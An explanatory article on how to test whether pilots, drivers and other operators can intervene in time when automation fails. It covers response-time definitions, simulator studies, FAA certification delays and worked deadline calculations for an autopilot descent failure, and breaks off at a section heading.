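# Testing whether a human operator can safely intervene when an autonomous aircraft or system goes wrong

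## What a test of human intervention measures

Tests of human intervention measure whether the person responsible for watching an automated system can correct it in time when it goes wrong. This person, the operator, may be a pilot on board, a safety pilot who rides along on trial flights, or a remote pilot on the ground. To intervene is to override, interrupt or replace what the automation is doing in order to keep the system safe. For example, a pilot intervenes by switching off an autopilot that is rolling the aircraft to one side, and a driver intervenes by braking when the car's driving system misses a motorcyclist.

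Aircraft designers count on human operators to intervene. Under the US rule on autopilots for large airliners, published in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a malfunction may not put hazardous loads on the airplane or create hazardous deviations from its flight path, assuming the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". Tests are needed to determine how long that period is and whether real pilots act within it.

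Definitions of "intervention" differ. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) limits the term to temporary changes after which the automation resumes, which excludes an emergency stop that permanently ends a process. *Defense Acquisition Magazine* (2025), a magazine for US military buyers, includes any protective pilot action that interrupts or overrides a task the automation is executing or ignoring. The broader definition suits safety testing better because a permanent shutdown is sometimes the right response, and automation can endanger an aircraft by failing to act.

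### From giving commands to supervising

Herrmann estimates that a driver who parks by hand judges the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the driver picks a space, starts the manoeuvre and watches. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah describe the same change in aircraft, military systems and processing plants, where the operator used to command the automation from inside the control loop and now supervises it from outside. They argue that test criteria and certification standards do not reflect this change because they date from the 1960s, when operators still made the operational decisions themselves.

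People who steer tend to feel errors through their hands, while supervisors have to look for them. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe a resulting mismatch in which the machine has the authority to act but a person remains responsible for the outcome, and so takes on monitoring as an extra task. They reject the conclusion that people are simply bad at monitoring. A much-cited 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and others made the narrower claim that people are poor *passive* monitors, and some poor monitoring comes from displays, tools or tasks that don't suit how people think. A test therefore measures how a person performs with a particular design.

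Users of software agents make the same shift by choice. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic studied how people use such agents, including its own programming agent, Claude Code. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often.

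### Two situations that call for intervention

Sometimes the automation does something wrong without any alert, and the operator has to notice. Engineers call this a silent failure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested such a failure in a driving simulator. While overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, the automated car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered across the rider's path, and it would hit the rider unless the participant stepped in. The experimenters varied the positions of the vehicles and the rider from trial to trial.

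In other cases the automation stops and hands control to the operator. Sherry and Bashatah give the example of Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice intermittently blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew were over the ocean at night, in a storm, with error messages streaming in. Automated vehicles may also need the operator when they leave their operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they can drive themselves safely. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* considers how much time the operator then needs. Software agents also hand control back to the user. In figures relayed by CFA UK, Claude Code pauses to ask the user a question more than twice as often as the user interrupts it on the most complex work.

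A handover is announced, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to deal with than a silent failure, because the operator may learn at once that something has happened and still have no idea what. Sherry and Bashatah conclude that the time people need can have a long tail, especially after a handover, meaning that a few responses take far longer than the typical one. Good results in tests of silent failures are therefore weak evidence that operators can manage handovers, and vice versa.

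### The chain of times

*AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on approving autopilots, divides the assessment of a failure into four elements: inserting the failure, the pilot's recognition of its effects, the pilot's reaction time, and the recovery. The self-parking car shows how they connect. Herrmann imagines a driver who sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. Suppose the car takes the wrong path and would reach that ground six seconds later. The driver notices after 2.5 seconds and presses the stop button one second after that. The car stops half a second later, and because it is moving at a crawl, nearly all of that half second is the delay before the brakes take effect.

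| Term | Meaning | Parking example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure onset | The moment the automation begins to act wrongly, whether or not anyone can yet see it | 0 s |
| Recognition time | From failure onset until the operator realises that something is wrong | 2.5 s |
| Reaction time | From recognition to the operator's first corrective action | 1 s |
| Response time | Recognition time plus reaction time | 3.5 s |
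| Recovery time | From the first corrective action until the system is safe again, including delays in the machine | 0.5 s |
| Time window | From failure onset until the hazardous event if nobody acts | 6 s |
| Deadline for action | The latest moment after failure onset at which a correct action still prevents the hazardous event | 5.5 s |

The driver acted with two seconds to spare. A tester could establish that from a recording, which would show when the failure began and when the driver pressed the button. The recording would not show when the driver recognized the failure, so the tester has to infer that, for example from eye movements or from what the driver reports afterwards.

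Slow failures lengthen the recognition time in particular. A notice in the Federal Register (1999) describes an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet in 1991. The crew saw failure lights for the navigation system, checked their other instruments and found the airplane in a steep right bank. It lost about 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before they recovered it. Investigators found that an autopilot fault could roll an airplane so gently that people on board would barely perceive it. Similarly, according to the FAA guidance, pilots in cruise may overlook a slow sideways deviation for a significant time unless the aircraft has a suitable bank-angle alarm.

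Published times are easy to misread unless the reader knows which interval each one covers, because authors start and stop the clock at different points. Sherry and Bashatah include the machine's delay, such as braking time, in the response time. On one slide, they also list the FAA's reaction times of 1 and 3 seconds as recognition times.

### Four ways an intervention fails

An operator can fail to intervene, intervene too late, take the wrong action, or intervene when nothing is wrong. Testers can count the first two together as misses, because in both cases the operator does not respond to a failure before the deadline for action. According to Neogi and colleagues, a pilot needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and the skill to intervene. A pilot who lacks awareness does nothing, one who lacks time acts late, and one who lacks skill is likely to take the wrong action.

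Sherry and Bashatah examined 48 road accidents involving automated vehicles and excluded 13 for lack of usable data, in some cases because the operator never acted. Excluding those cases is understandable because there was no response to time, but it means that an average response time covers only the people who responded. Ten of the remaining accidents were rear-end collisions, and in three of those, harder braking by the driver would have prevented the crash.

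The other seven rear-end collisions fit none of the four descriptions. The car was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late, and avoiding a collision would have required a deceleration of more than 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity. No operator could have intervened in time. Anyone who scored these cases as human failures would try to fix them with training, when the vehicle's speed or sensors needed to change.

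A needless intervention is one the operator makes when the automation was acting correctly. Herrmann connects it with under-trust, or trusting the system less than its reliability warrants. Under-trust adds to the operator's workload and worsens the performance of the whole system. Over-trust, or trusting the system more than its reliability warrants, also reduces efficiency, and it endangers equipment and lives. Testers have to count both needless interventions and missed failures, because an operator who takes control at every small irregularity will rarely miss a failure and will score very well in a trial that contains only failures.

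More monitoring does not remove the problem either. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University computer simulation of a day of 60 drone delivery flights, in which one aircraft had a degraded battery. None of the monitoring schemes the researchers tried achieved perfect detection without false alarms. Accuracy depended on who held which information and when they checked.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

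A test is repeatable if the same team gets the same result again using the same method on the same system. It is reproducible if another team runs it, or the same method is used on another system, and the result either agrees with the first or differs for a known reason. Its validity is the degree to which the result predicts what operators will do in service, and it can be very low even if the test is highly repeatable.

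In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues put 20 airline pilots through the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot must first push the nose down. The simulator caused the stall by adding a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and shifting the trim to pitch the nose up. In one run, the pilots knew the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the other run, the experimenters led them to believe they had moved on to an exercise about sensory illusions, and the stall began while they were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. Some pilots flew the announced stall first, and others flew the surprise stall first.

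The mean response time was 2.02 seconds for the announced stall and 4.12 seconds for the surprise stall. Sixteen of the 20 pilots correctly began the recovery with a nose-down input when they expected the stall, but only six did when it was a surprise.

The simulator delivers an identical disturbance in every announced stall, so a team that repeated the test with similar pilots could expect response times close to two seconds again. But that figure is only about half the time pilots take when a stall surprises them, and the announced test also greatly overestimates how many do the right thing first. Surprise may not account for the whole gap, since Landman and colleagues note that distraction probably affected the times as well. All 20 pilots also recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Still, distraction is common in service, so a test without surprise or distraction leaves out two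 of the things that slow pilots down.

Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams had already found a similar pattern in a Boeing 747 simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised, but frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international panel's report after two fatal accidents, cites the same research as showing that recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than those in FAA guidance, even for expected events.

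Both experiments reproduce the general finding that pilots perform worse in unexpected conditions, but they do not give a common response time because the failures and the aircraft differed. Even if two laboratories' response times matched to a tenth of a second, both could be wrong about pilots in service if the laboratories announced the failure beforehand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points to this gap in certification flying, where a test pilot knows exactly which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while a pilot on a routine passenger flight expects none.

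### Who needs the tests

Designers need these tests to check the crew response they assumed when they judged how dangerous a failure would be. Neogi and colleagues report that aircraft manufacturers run such checks, each by its own internal process, and that the industry has no well-established document on how to do it. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, issued recommendations about the assumptions on pilot response behind the 737 MAX, and Congress passed a law. Once the FAA has issued the regulations that the law calls for, it may not certify a new or amended airliner type unless the applicant has used realistic pilot response times, supported by test data, analysis or other technical validation. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, urges industry to develop a method for demonstrating those times with representative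 operators, meaning participants whose training and experience match those of the people who will use the system in service. Flight-test teams and buyers need results they can compare, and the Defense Acquisition Magazine article proposes a rating scale for pilot interventions for that purpose, simple enough for readers with limited expertise.

The work proceeds in roughly this order:

1. Choose the failure and calculate the time available.
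2. Establish what certification requires, including flight tests in which the pilot waits for a fixed delay before responding.
3. Run simulator trials in which the failure comes unexpectedly.
4. Score detection and correct action as well as speed.
5. Calculate the chance that an intervention fails, and the number of trials needed to support the figure.
6. Record and rate interventions in flight tests and in service.
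7. Test remote operators and operators who supervise several aircraft.
8. Find out why results differ between aircraft, and make them comparable.
9. Decide what the evidence can and cannot establish.

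## Choosing the failure and calculating the time available

A useful test needs a failure that a person could plausibly correct and whose consequences depend on whether they do. Designers can find such failures in the aircraft's safety assessment, where they have already assumed what the crew will do. The standard method for building it is functional hazard assessment. Some designers add System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that also covers accidents in which no component fails.

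### Functional hazard assessment

Analysts start with the functions the aircraft must perform, such as holding its descent path on approach. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or worked wrongly, with or without a warning to the crew. They then grade the consequences, from minor to catastrophic, and the worse the grade, the rarer the failure has to be. According to Neogi and colleagues, the industry standard for this work, ARP4761A, also requires analysts to describe the crew's expected response to each failure. A separate human factors team does the analysis behind those descriptions.

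The severity grade given to a failure can depend on how the pilot is expected to respond. If an autopilot fault steepens the descent on approach and nobody acts, the aircraft hits the ground. If analysts assume that the pilot pulls up in time, they can give the fault a milder grade, and the designer can accept a less reliable autopilot. Tests are therefore most needed for failures whose grade would be worse if the pilot did nothing. A long service history can sometimes replace a test, but Neogi and colleagues expect more cases without such a history as electric air taxis divide work between pilot and machine in new ways.

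The analysis starts from functions that fail, so analysts can overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. They can also assume, without noticing, that the operator will respond as pilots did in older cockpits. Neogi and colleagues point out that the standard implicitly assumes a traditional relationship between pilot and aircraft.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In STPA, analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands running one way and feedback the other. The diagram includes the pilot as a controller whose mental picture of the aircraft may be wrong. For every command, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe, then write scenarios that explain what could make it so.

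In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, while a safety pilot on board stood ready to take over. The researchers distinguish four types of unsafe command. A command can be missing, mistimed or out of place, much like the failed interventions described earlier. It can also last too long or end too soon. For example, a pilot might pull up from a wrong descent in time but ease off before the descent has stopped. A tester who records only when the pilot first acts would score that as a success.

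Hobbs and colleagues also interviewed people with a stake in the project and listed conditions that could lead to an accident. One is a pilot whose abilities are impaired, for example by overload, disorientation or distraction by the autonomous aircraft's behaviour. They linked this condition to five of their six hazards, so it is an obvious one to include in a trial.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems that standard methods miss. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard assessment. The participants found flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and all of them considered STPA a stronger way to identify assumptions about human behaviour.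 Most also believed it would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, though they already knew how those accidents had happened. These conclusions rest largely on the participants' own survey answers, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The method also depends heavily on an experienced leader, and learning that role typically takes years of practice.

STPA produces scenarios without times or probabilities. One participant in the project thought this was a strength, because putting a number on human performance ignores context and is therefore misleading. That is a fair objection to a general figure for "pilot reliability", but it applies less to a time measured for one failure, in one cockpit, at one stage of flight. A tester can use functional hazard assessment to see how much depends on the pilot, and STPA to see what might lead the pilot to do the wrong thing.

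### Writing a testable assumption

Hobbs and colleagues assume that the pilots or the ground crew will detect any unplanned condition, and that the pilots will then take control and end the test. This assumption is reasonable in an early plan, but it is hard to test because it doesn't include a cue for the pilots to notice or a deadline for acting.

Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams*, offer a more exact way to write a response. They split each step of a procedure into a cue, a decision and an action, and record where the cue comes from, such as a display, a colleague's call or the operator's memory. They then grade the cue, rating it best if it is in view, stands out from its surroundings and has a label that matches the task.

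Two accidents show why this detail matters. *Model-Based Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures’ Role in Abnormal and Emergency Events* (Bashatah and Sherry, 2022) discusses Lion Air 610, the first of the two 737 MAX crashes. The crew needed a procedure that began with continuous movement of the trim wheel, a cockpit wheel that turns as the tail is adjusted to raise or lower the nose. The faulty system moved the wheel in 26 separate bursts, and the crew never began the procedure. On American Airlines 965, which flew into a mountain in Colombia in 1995, the crew reacted immediately to the terrain warning and would have scored well on a test that measured only the time to the first action. But the escape procedure didn't include retracting the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, because its designers assumed the crew would remember to do it.

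For the wrong descent on approach, a testable assumption could look like this:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Failure | At 600 ft above the ground, the autopilot begins to descend at 30 ft/s (1,800 ft per minute) when it should not |
| Alert | None |
| Cue | The altimeter and vertical speed indicator, and the view outside in clear weather |
| Action | The pilot takes over and pulls up at 0.25 g until the descent stops |
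| Conditions | A routine flight, with normal approach duties and no reason to expect a failure |
| Hazardous event | The aircraft goes below 100 ft |
| Deadline for action | To be calculated |

### The time available and the time taken

In 2017, Houda Kourdali and Lance Sherry of George Mason University set out a method for calculating whether an operator has enough time to respond. The *available operational time window*, which some later papers call "allowable", is the time between the condition that calls for a response and the hazardous event. *Time on procedure* is the time from that same condition until the operator has dealt with the hazard. The *procedure buffer time* is the available window minus the time on procedure, and a negative buffer means that the procedure took too long.

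This window is the same as the time window defined earlier if the clock starts at failure onset. In their accident study, Bashatah and Sherry start it at the first cue. If the wrong descent became visible only two seconds after it began, their window would be two seconds shorter. Either starting point works if the tester uses it for both the window and the pilot's time. Measuring the window from failure onset but the pilot's time from the first cue would overstate the pilot's spare time by two seconds.

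The window and the time on procedure both vary from one occasion to the next. In *A Model-Based Approach for the Qualification of Standard Operating Procedures*, Bashatah and Sherry (2021) attribute variation in the window to the vehicle's performance and the environment, and variation in time on procedure to the people performing it. Haworth, Feary and Mumaw write in *Response Timing*, a paper for a working group on airliner rules, that data recorded on ordinary flights can show how much the window varies.

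Operator response times can vary widely. For their simulations, Bashatah and colleagues give each operator action a shortest, most likely and longest time. When a cue is visible but its label does not match the task, the most likely time is 0.08 seconds for a daily action and 121 seconds for one done once a year or less. The longest time for the rare action is 350 seconds, which is oddly far more than the 120 seconds they allow at most when there is no cue at all. A misleading label may be worse than none, but the figures are safer for comparing designs than for predicting how long a real pilot will take.

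With this much variation, averages are a poor basis for design, because roughly half of all crews would take longer than the average. Haworth and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for the 95th percentile, the time that only one crew in 20 exceeds. They also recommend measuring that time for the particular alert, and question the fixed delays that regulators prescribe. For the time available, Bashatah and colleagues use the 5th percentile, so that only one occasion in 20 offers less. For nuclear plants, *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024) similarly warns that single values can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. Using the full distributions of crew time and available time also lets analysts calculate the probability of a late response.

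### Working out the deadline

In the approach example, the aircraft is 500 ft above the 100 ft limit. Descending at 30 ft/s, it reaches the limit in 16.7 seconds, which is the time window.

The pilot has to act earlier than that, because the aircraft keeps sinking after the pilot moves the controls. The controls take 0.8 seconds to have any effect, and the aircraft loses 24 ft in that time. It then pulls up at 0.25 g, or about 8.05 ft/s². Stopping a descent of 30 ft/s at that rate takes 30 ÷ 8.05 = 3.7 seconds and another 30² ÷ (2 × 8.05) = 56 ft. The recovery therefore needs 80 ft in all, so the pilot must act no lower than 180 ft. The aircraft reaches that height after losing 420 ft, which puts the deadline for action at 420 ÷ 30 = 14.0 seconds.

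| Event, if the pilot acts at the deadline | Time after failure onset | Height |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot begins the wrong descent | 0 s | 600 ft |
| The pilot moves the controls | 14.0 s | 180 ft |
| The controls take effect | 14.8 s | 156 ft |
| The time window ends | 16.7 s | 114 ft |
| The aircraft levels off | 18.5 s | 100 ft |

The recovery succeeds with no time to spare, but it ends 1.9 seconds after the time window does. Sherry and Bashatah propose that designers show that time on procedure, plus a margin, is shorter than the window. This pilot fails that test because the time on procedure is 18.5 seconds and the window is 16.7 seconds. To pass, even with no margin, the pilot would have to act by 12.1 seconds, so the tester would wrongly fail every response between 12.1 and 14.0 seconds. Haworth and colleagues recommend essentially the same comparison for low-speed alerts.

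The comparison is wrong because the window is calculated for a flight on which nobody acts. Once the pilot pulls up, the aircraft descends more and more slowly, so it no longer reaches 100 ft at 16.7 seconds. The pull-up takes 3.7 seconds but uses only as much height as 1.9 seconds of uncorrected descent. The self-parking car did not show this problem because nearly all of its recovery time was a delay before the brakes took effect, and each second of delay uses up a full second of the window.

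A narrower definition of time on procedure causes the opposite error. Bashatah and colleagues count only the operator's actions in their simulations. By that measure, a pilot who finished acting at 16.0 seconds would pass with 0.7 seconds to spare, even though the aircraft sank to 40 ft.

Sherry and Bashatah's comparison errs on the safe side here, which some designers may welcome, but the size of the hidden margin depends on the manoeuvre. With a gentler pull-up of 0.15 g, it grows from 1.9 to 3.1 seconds, for reasons unrelated to the pilot. It is clearer to calculate the true deadline and then subtract an explicit margin.

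For a steady descent, the general formula is:

deadline = (starting height − lowest safe height) ÷ descent rate − control delay − descent rate ÷ (2 × pull-up acceleration)

Modest changes in the circumstances move the deadline a long way:

| Circumstances | Time window | Deadline for action |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16.7 s | 14.0 s |
| Failure at 400 ft instead of 600 ft | 10.0 s | 7.3 s |
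| Descent at 40 ft/s instead of 30 ft/s | 12.5 s | 9.2 s |
| Pull-up at 0.15 g instead of 0.25 g | 16.7 s | 12.8 s |

In the last case the window does not change at all, although the pilot has 1.2 seconds less to act.

The formula assumes that the aircraft has enough speed to pull up without more thrust. Asiana 214 did not have enough speed in 2013, when it became too slow on approach to San Francisco and struck a seawall. Investigators concluded that the low-speed alert, about 11 seconds before impact, came too late to help. Haworth and colleagues list further delays for failures like this. The alerting system may take many seconds if other alerts are active, the engines need time to build up thrust, and the aircraft needs time to accelerate and climb. Many of these delays overlap, so a designer should work out the longest chain of events that have to follow one another instead of adding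 up every delay.

### Failures that nobody can correct

Sometimes the deadline passes before anyone could know that something is wrong. This appears to have happened in most of the rear-end crashes that Sherry and Bashatah analysed, where seven of the ten drivers would have had to brake harder than 0.7 g.

If a stationary vehicle comes into view 150 ft ahead of a car travelling at 60 mph (88 ft/s), the time window is 1.7 seconds. Stopping at 0.7 g takes 172 ft, so the deadline for braking is a quarter of a second before the vehicle comes into view. A tester who calculated only the window would put drivers through a trial that none of them could pass.

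The seven-in-ten figure is uncertain. It comes from unpublished work on a handful of crashes, and it depends on the braking limit, since some cars can brake harder than 0.7 g on a dry road and most can't on a wet one. Sherry and Bashatah also mention changing lanes, so a driver who could not stop might still have steered clear. In the crash they illustrate, a car with only a forward collision warning hit a stopped vehicle on a motorway ramp. Drivers with that system still do the driving, so the crash is weak evidence of how well people supervise automation, although the same physical limit applies to drivers who are supervising.

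In other cases there is no deadline to calculate, because the operator has no control that works. Neogi and colleagues consider an electric aircraft with eight rotors that suffers a catastrophic fault in the part of its flight control system that controls the rotors. They doubt that the pilot could do much, if anything, to recover. In all the designs they discuss, the pilot flies through a computer, so pulling on the stick does nothing if the computer can no longer command the rotors.

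A control can also stop working partway through a failure. Bashatah and Sherry describe Singapore Airlines 237, which banked left 50 ft above the runway at Munich. When the crew tried to abandon the landing, the go-around button no longer worked because the left wheels had already touched the ground. The crew had only the ten seconds between the bank and touchdown to press it, even if the aircraft's height and speed might otherwise have allowed more time.

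A procedure can also take longer than the time available. Swissair 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after a fire on board. Its two smoke procedures could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the crew had only 18. Bashatah and Sherry attribute such cases partly to procedures that gain steps over the years. Shortening the procedures could give crews enough time to handle some of these failures.

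### When the pilot gets no credit

If no one can correct a failure in time, analysts should grade it as if the pilot did nothing. The designer must then make the failure rare enough for that grade or change the design. Neogi and colleagues would also question giving credit for a pilot's intervention when the pilot has enough time but lacks the awareness or skill to use it.

One option is to let a machine make the correction. Haworth and colleagues cite automatic braking and automatic rudder movement after an engine failure as examples. The new function needs its own hazard assessment, since a system that pulls up automatically can also do so at the wrong moment.

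Another option is to give the pilot more time. Haworth and colleagues suggest an alert for an unstable approach, which would come before the aircraft gets dangerously slow. Limiting the automation can also give the pilot more time. Suppose trials showed that pilots need up to 20 seconds to respond to the wrong descent. The designer could limit the autopilot's descent rate to 20 ft/s, which would move the deadline from 14 to 23 seconds. Or the designer could keep the 30 ft/s limit and forbid using that autopilot below 780 ft, where the deadline is exactly 20 seconds.

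The test aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues consider already work this way. They confine experimental software to a small part of what the aircraft can safely do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If the software crosses a limit, a monitor switches it off and returns control to the pilot. But the pilot then faces a sudden handover, which needs its own deadline and test.

There is good reason to leave pilots the means to act even when they get no credit. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

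## What certification requires, and flight tests with a fixed response delay

In certification flight tests of autopilot failures, the test pilot waits for a prescribed time before correcting the failure, and the testers measure how far the aircraft strays. The result shows whether the aircraft stays safe if the pilot acts after that delay. It does not show whether pilots in service would act that soon, and the two 737 MAX accidents showed how dangerous it is to assume that they would.

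For airliners, the delays come from AC 25.1329-1C, the FAA's advisory circular on autopilots. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation. The FAA states in a draft revision of its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* that following such guidance is voluntary. But a manufacturer that proposes its own method has to persuade the FAA to accept it, so using the published delays is easier.

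### How testers fly the test

Under the current edition of the flight test guide, the FAA's *AC 25-7D* (2018), manufacturers fly the failures that their safety assessment picks out for validation in flight. Autopilots vary slightly within their permitted tolerances, so testers looking for dangerous loads or deviations set the autopilot to the upper limit. Each test then follows the same steps:

1. Engineers simulate the failure so that the aircraft moves as it would in a real one. They choose the worst combination of weight, balance, flap setting, height, speed and thrust.
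2. The testers establish the recognition point, when a pilot flying on instruments could be expected to realise that something must be done.
3. The test pilot waits for the prescribed reaction time.
4. The pilot disengages or overpowers the autopilot and returns the aircraft to its normal attitude, without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force on the controls.
5. The testers measure the excursion, such as the height lost, the bank angle reached or the load on the structure.

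The recognition point depends on the type of failure. A hardover suddenly drives a control to its limit, and the pilot recognizes it from the aircraft's motion or an alert. The FAA does not normally accept a recognition time of less than one second for a hardover, and a manufacturer that claims one has to justify it, perhaps with more tests. Movement of the control column or wheel does not count as a cue on its own.

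A slowover takes the aircraft off its path gradually, so the manufacturer and the FAA have to agree on what the pilot would notice. In cruise, they can assume that the pilot would notice a climb or descent from the altitude alert. On an instrument approach, they can assume that the pilot would notice a deviation of one dot on the glide path display in changing winds, and half a dot or even less in smooth air. The FAA's previous circular did not cover failures too gentle for the crew to perceive, so the NTSB had pressed for guidance on them, according to the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006).

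The reaction time depends on how closely the FAA expects the pilot to be watching:

| Phase of flight | Wait after the recognition point |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 s |
| Manoeuvring flight, such as turns | 1 s |
| Approach | 1 s |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 ft | None |

The choice of delay can decide whether a design passes. In a turn, testers insert the failure at a normal bank angle, and the bank may not exceed 60 degrees after the recognition and reaction times have elapsed. Suppose a fault rolls the aircraft at 10 degrees per second from a bank of 30 degrees. With one second for recognition and one for reaction, the bank reaches 50 degrees and the design passes. If the reaction time were three seconds, as it is for cruise, the bank would reach 70 degrees and the design would fail.

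The FAA suggests using a high-fidelity simulator for failures that are too hazardous to insert in flight. But if the pilot in the simulator still waits for a prescribed time before responding, the test still evaluates the aircraft rather than the pilot.

### Where the three seconds belong

The three seconds in AC 25.1329-1C are reaction time, counted from the recognition point. Adding the one-second minimum for recognising a hardover gives the four seconds often cited in discussions of the 737 MAX. Treating the three seconds as recognition time starts the count too early and leaves the pilot no time to react.

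According to the FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968), earlier certification programmes counted three seconds from the aircraft's first response, which testers detected with an accelerometer. Pilots have no such instrument in normal operations, so the FAA moved the start of the count to the moment when the pilot becomes aware of the malfunction. This made the test stricter because the aircraft also strays before the pilot notices.

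The FAA called the three-second delay reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. It gave the same reason for the one-second delay on low approaches. The circular contains no measurements of how long pilots took to respond.

Section 25.255 of the US airliner regulations also uses a three-second figure, but for trim, the adjustment that relieves the pilot of holding a constant force on the controls. According to the eCFR's *Out-of-trim characteristics*, testers start with the aircraft out of trim by the amount the trim system moves in three seconds, or by the largest error the autopilot could hold in level flight at high-speed cruise, if that is greater. They then check that the pilot can still control the aircraft. The test does not require anyone to wait three seconds, and the section does not cover how quickly a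 pilot responds.

The requirement goes back to early jets that dived at high speed after getting out of trim. According to the FAA, the elevator, which normally raises and lowers the nose, was too weak to pull the aircraft out of the dive. The force of the air could also stall the motor that should have corrected the trim.

Even so, section 25.255 can rest on an unstated assumption about the pilot. If an automatic system keeps moving the trim, the error stays within three seconds' worth of movement only if someone or something stops it by then. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that the FAA review the three-second figure, particularly for designs that rely on the pilot to notice and stop a runaway.

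Under the flight test guide, pilots also let the aircraft accelerate for three seconds beyond its maximum operating speed in some overspeed tests before they begin to recover. The three seconds start when the aircraft passes that speed, so they don't measure a pilot's recognition time or reaction time after an autopilot failure.

### Fixed delays in the approach example

In the approach example, the wrong descent begins at 600 ft. If the pilot acts four seconds later, the aircraft is at 480 ft. The recovery takes another 80 ft, so the lowest point is 400 ft, far above the 100 ft limit.

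Four seconds is longer than the FAA's timings for a hardover on approach, which total two seconds. But the wrong descent might be gradual enough to count as a slowover, in which case the recognition time depends on the instruments. Suppose the aircraft was following a normal 3-degree glide path at 140 knots and one dot on the display represents 0.35 degrees. The deviation would reach one dot after about 3.7 seconds, and the pilot would act a second later.

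| Assumption | Pilot acts after | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|
| Hardover on approach: 1 s recognition, 1 s reaction | 2.0 s | 460 ft |
| Four-second delay: 1 s recognition, 3 s reaction | 4.0 s | 400 ft |
| Slowover: recognition at one dot, 1 s reaction | 4.7 s | about 380 ft |
| Deadline for action | 14.0 s | 100 ft |

The aircraft passes easily under every assumption, and the four-second delay leaves ten seconds to spare, because the failure develops slowly and the recovery is quick. This is useful to know about the aircraft, but the testers chose the response time themselves, so they would have got the same 400 ft even if every airline pilot took 20 seconds to notice the descent.

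### What fixed delays do well

Fixed delays remove most of the variation between pilots, which makes the test repeatable. If an aircraft loses 140 ft of altitude with one autopilot and 250 ft with another after the same delay, the difference comes mainly from the machines. The test is also cheap, because the manufacturer doesn't need to recruit a group of pilots, keep the failure secret from them and replace each one after the first surprise.

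The FAA traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload but left the crew responsible for the flight path, according to a 1999 Federal Register notice. Its criteria therefore dealt mainly with how an autopilot failure affected the aircraft.

The results are also used to limit how low the autopilot can be used. When an approach has no vertical guidance and the autopilot has no protection against its own failures, the FAA typically sets the autopilot's minimum height at 50 ft or twice the height lost in the worst failure, whichever is greater. In the approach example, a two-second delay leads to a loss of 140 ft, so the minimum height is 280 ft.

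The doubling gives the pilot more time than the test assumed. If the same failure began at 280 ft, the pilot could wait (280 − 80) ÷ 30 = 6.7 seconds, more than three times the prescribed delay, and still level off just above the ground. The aircraft would then have no height left for obstacles or a slower pull-up.

On approaches with vertical guidance, testers record the aircraft's whole path, including the points where the failure began, the pilot recognised it and the recovery started. They compare this path with an imaginary line that rises one foot for every 29 feet of distance from the runway. In the 1968 version of the method, the line starts 15 feet above the runway threshold. The minimum height for using the autopilot is the height at which the dip in the path just touches the line.

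An aircraft on a normal glide path has about 220 ft of room above the line at a height of 600 ft, but only about 85 ft at 200 ft. The same failure and delay can therefore be acceptable early in an approach and unacceptable near its end. Testing with a fixed delay is a good way to find where this changes.

### What fixed delays leave out

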